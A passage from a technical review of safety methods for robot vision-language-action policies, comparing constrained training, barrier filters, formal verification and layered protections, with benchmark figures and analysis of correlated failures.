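A limit on an average is much weaker than a barrier condition, which applies at every moment. Suppose the limit b is an average of one broken glass per run. A policy that breaks ten glasses in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, satisfies the constraint.

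The table compares this training with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the average cost.

| Task | FLaRe | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 / 12.36 | 86.5 / 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2 / 7.08 | 92.8 / 0.37 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5 / 43.36 | 63.7 / 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by 83.6% and average completion rose from 78% to 81%. This is a very good result, as filters often do worse on completion. But the fetching robot still had about eight units of cost per run.

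*ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes such residual violations to the soft penalty. Its method trains a network to estimate, from images, whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. The robot learns to pursue the task inside that region and to recover near its edge. The region resembles a shield's winning region, except that it is a learned estimate. Compared with SafeVLA, the method lowered the safety cost by 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13 on average over five benchmarks.

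Training on safe demonstrations also helps, but the measured benefit depends on whether violations are counted across all runs or only those in which the robot touches a relevant object. Before Peng and colleagues trained π0.5, it touched a relevant object in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. Afterwards it touched an object in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 17.5% of all runs. SmolVLA also became safer in the runs where it touched something, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. Before training, it had mostly done nothing and so had few chances to break a rule.

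Better policies may also be safer simply because they are more capable. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), 28.8% of failures by OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies tested, were unsafe, compared with 54.4% for ACT, a weaker one. All four policies tested still behaved unsafely in some runs, including some in which they completed the task.

### The same policy with each kind of protection

The results so far come from different robots, tasks and definitions of harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares methods more directly, because every method started from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The tests used SafeLIBERO, the tabletop benchmark on which Hu and colleagues tested their filter AEGIS.

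SafeDojo is itself a training method. The policy is trained inside a *world model*, here a network that generates video of what would happen after each action, while a second network predicts collisions. The table shows the paper's results averaged over 16 tasks with 50 runs each. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that avoided a collision, completed the task, and did both, in that order.

| Protection | Obstacle beside the target | Obstacle in the path |
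|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 63.9 / 52.1 / 39.0 | 70.6 / 52.1 / 43.4 |
| AEGIS filter added | 81.5 / 32.4 / 28.5 | 88.5 / 33.1 / 30.5 |
| SafeVLA training | 71.3 / 54.3 / 45.0 | 75.9 / 56.5 / 49.5 |
| SafeDojo training | 72.8 / 64.5 / 53.3 | 73.8 / 57.0 / 49.6 |

The filter is the best choice for minimising collisions, but training is better for completing the most tasks without a collision. The paper emphasises collision-free task completion, on which its own method comes first.

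The right-hand column tests generalisation, since the training used only obstacles beside the target. The filter improved collision avoidance by about 18 percentage points in both the old and new layouts, while SafeDojo's gain over demonstrations alone shrank from 9 points to 3. Each figure comes from 800 runs, so some of that drop could be chance, but it fits Hu and colleagues' objection that safety training leaves the robot dependent on how well its policy generalises to unfamiliar scenes. *SafeDojo* objects that barrier filters need precise geometry and calibrated cameras that an open-world robot won't have.

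AEGIS cut OpenVLA-OFT's task completion rate from 52.1% to 32.4% here, although it had raised π0.5's rate in its developers' tests. One likely reason is that π0.5 collided in more than four fifths of runs without the filter, so preventing collisions removed a major cause of failure. OpenVLA-OFT had already learned to avoid most collisions and had less to gain. Hu and colleagues also observed the filter pushing the robot's hand higher than it usually went in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, so they had less reason to tune AEGIS.

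Explicit rules don't necessarily reduce task completion. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* applies the constraint while the policy is still generating its actions. It reports 76.75% completion on SafeLIBERO's longest tasks, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS, and fewer collisions. AEGIS also guards only the hand, whereas the multi-link filter by Agarwal and Raghunathan more than halved collisions with hardly any change in task completion.

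The methods also differ in how much training they need. AEGIS needs none. SafeDojo's world model and collision predictor learned from 750 simulated runs with collisions for each group of four tasks, and one of the SafeVLA policies had 4,282 unsafe runs during training. Letting a real arm practise like this beside a person would be too dangerous, so training of this kind depends on a simulator or a world model.

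On a real Franka arm with a box in its way, a policy trained only on demonstrations completed 5 of 50 trials safely. The number rose to 8 with AEGIS, 18 with SafeVLA training and 35 with SafeDojo training. This is strong evidence that SafeDojo produced the most useful robot, but weaker evidence about harm, because a trial counts as a failure whether the arm stopped short of the box or crashed into it.

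Simulated violation rates can't settle that question either. Peng and colleagues ran three policies in twelve matched pairs of simulated and physical settings, with 30 runs in each setting. The simulated and physical rates of safe completion were strongly correlated (0.88), but the violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person rather than the automaton scored them. Even so, a ranking by simulated violations may not hold in a real kitchen.

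### Can anyone guarantee safety in the physical world?

Some researchers think neither good test scores nor good training will ever be enough for dangerous systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
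- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or other certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in that world model

The barrier filters and shields described earlier are small examples. The equations for the arm are a world model, h ≥ 0 is a specification, and the invariance proof serves as the verifier.

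The paper's main argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles by a driverless car are evidence of a low failure rate only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper cites bridge building as a hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

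Andrew Dickson takes the opposite view in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model matches it. For the threats people worry about most, he says, the physics and biology are too complicated to model, and nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

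Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. Under their definition, the model must cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, but it doesn't have to be exact. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a model's assumptions can be cautious enough to hold and still let the robot do useful work. Suppose a robot arm takes half a second to stop and must be still before a person's hand can reach it. The engineer only has to assume a top speed for the hand, not predict what the person will do. At 2 metres a second, the arm must begin to stop when the hand is 1 metre away. If the engineer doubts that figure and assumes 5 metres a second, the distance becomes 2.5 metres, and the safety argument still holds, though the arm gets less done.

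The lamp whose cord is caught on the pitcher has no limit to look up, such as a top speed. A cautious model would have to assume that anything might be attached to the lamp, and then the robot might never move a lamp. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for the lamp but fairly weak for the arm's braking distance.

Since 2024, robotics research has produced more guarantees of the limited kind. One example is CORE's certificate for 90% of journeys, which shows how much such a figure can depend on a single assumption about repeated misses by the same model. World models have also improved. Given one moment that led to a collision and one that didn't, SafeDojo's predictor ranks the dangerous one as riskier 91% to 97% of the time, which is accurate enough for training a policy but far from accurate enough for a proof.

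#### Where verified software broke

Software engineers have more experience with formal verification than roboticists do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems for sharing data among several computers, all with machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

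Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

For a robot, this suggests that the theorem is more reliable than the parts around it. The trials of CORE and RoboGuard fit the same pattern, since both systems enforced what they received and failed when a boundary or formula was wrong or missing. The earlier sum P(M) + P(I) + P(S) assumes that the proof is sound and that the filter's code does what the proof describes. The two tool bugs suggest adding a fourth term for the chance that either assumption is false.

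A bug count doesn't measure how often each bug would cause trouble. Distributed software also has an easier environment than a robot, because it has to handle lost or repeated messages but not physical situations such as a newspaper left on top of a laptop.

### Several imperfect layers

A third group would combine imperfect protections, expecting that one will usually catch what another misses. The SafeDojo paper recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight to its own training method. Peng and colleagues suggest that the same specification could help choose the training data, set the training costs and block actions at run time.

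Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent layers that each miss 1 hazard in 100 would both miss the same hazard in 1 case out of 10,000.

That calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the layers fail independently. Suppose a plan checker and a motion filter each miss 100 hazards in 10,000, and both use the same camera. In 50 of the 10,000 cases, glare hides the hazard from the camera and both layers fail. Their other misses are independent. The table shows how many hazards get past every layer.

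| Layers | All failures independent | Same camera, 50 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 50 |
| Three | 0.01 | 50 |
| Two, plus a touch sensor that misses 1 hazard in 10 | 0.1 | 5 |

A third layer on the same camera achieves almost nothing, however good it is. The touch sensor is a far worse detector than either of the others, yet it removes nine tenths of the remaining failures because glare doesn't affect it. (It also has to act before the contact does harm, which is possible with a glass and hopeless with a blade.)

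Nguyen and colleagues measured safety costs for a standard policy and a safety-trained one, each with and without a check on the next action. Their figures allow a rough test of whether training and the check work independently, in which case the fractions of the cost they leave should multiply. In the fetching task, for example, the check alone leaves 20% of the standard policy's cost and training alone leaves 23%, so together they should leave about 4.5%.

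| Task | Neither | Check only | Training only | Both, if reductions multiply | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 1.66 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Find object | 7.97 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fetch | 15.05 | 2.97 | 3.47 | 0.68 | 1.74 |

Combining the training with the check gave the lowest cost in every task. But in two of the three tasks, that cost was at least twice what would have remained if the two protections had worked independently. Presumably the check and the training often fail on the same hazards. The comparison is only approximate because it uses average costs rather than counts of failures. Adding the check also lowered task completion.

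Giving the layers separate sensors doesn't help if they share a list of hazards. An engineer might put a policy trained on SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard behind a filter written from the same five. If that list leaves out cords, the training never penalises pulling one and the filter never forbids it. Tsai and colleagues ask whether the layers together preserve the same physical protection from the request to the outcome, and point out that protection can fail even when every component works as intended. Kim and colleagues add that errors pass from one layer to the next. A planner that misreads the goal can send a valid but dangerous plan to the layers below, which then check the wrong thing.

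Testing can use the same list too. ManiGuard uses one set of formulas both to select demonstrations that are safe enough to train on and to judge whether the trained policy behaved safely. This makes the results consistent, but a hazard missing from the formulas can go unnoticed in the training data, the policy and the final score. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a "safe" label means only that the robot broke none of their written rules.
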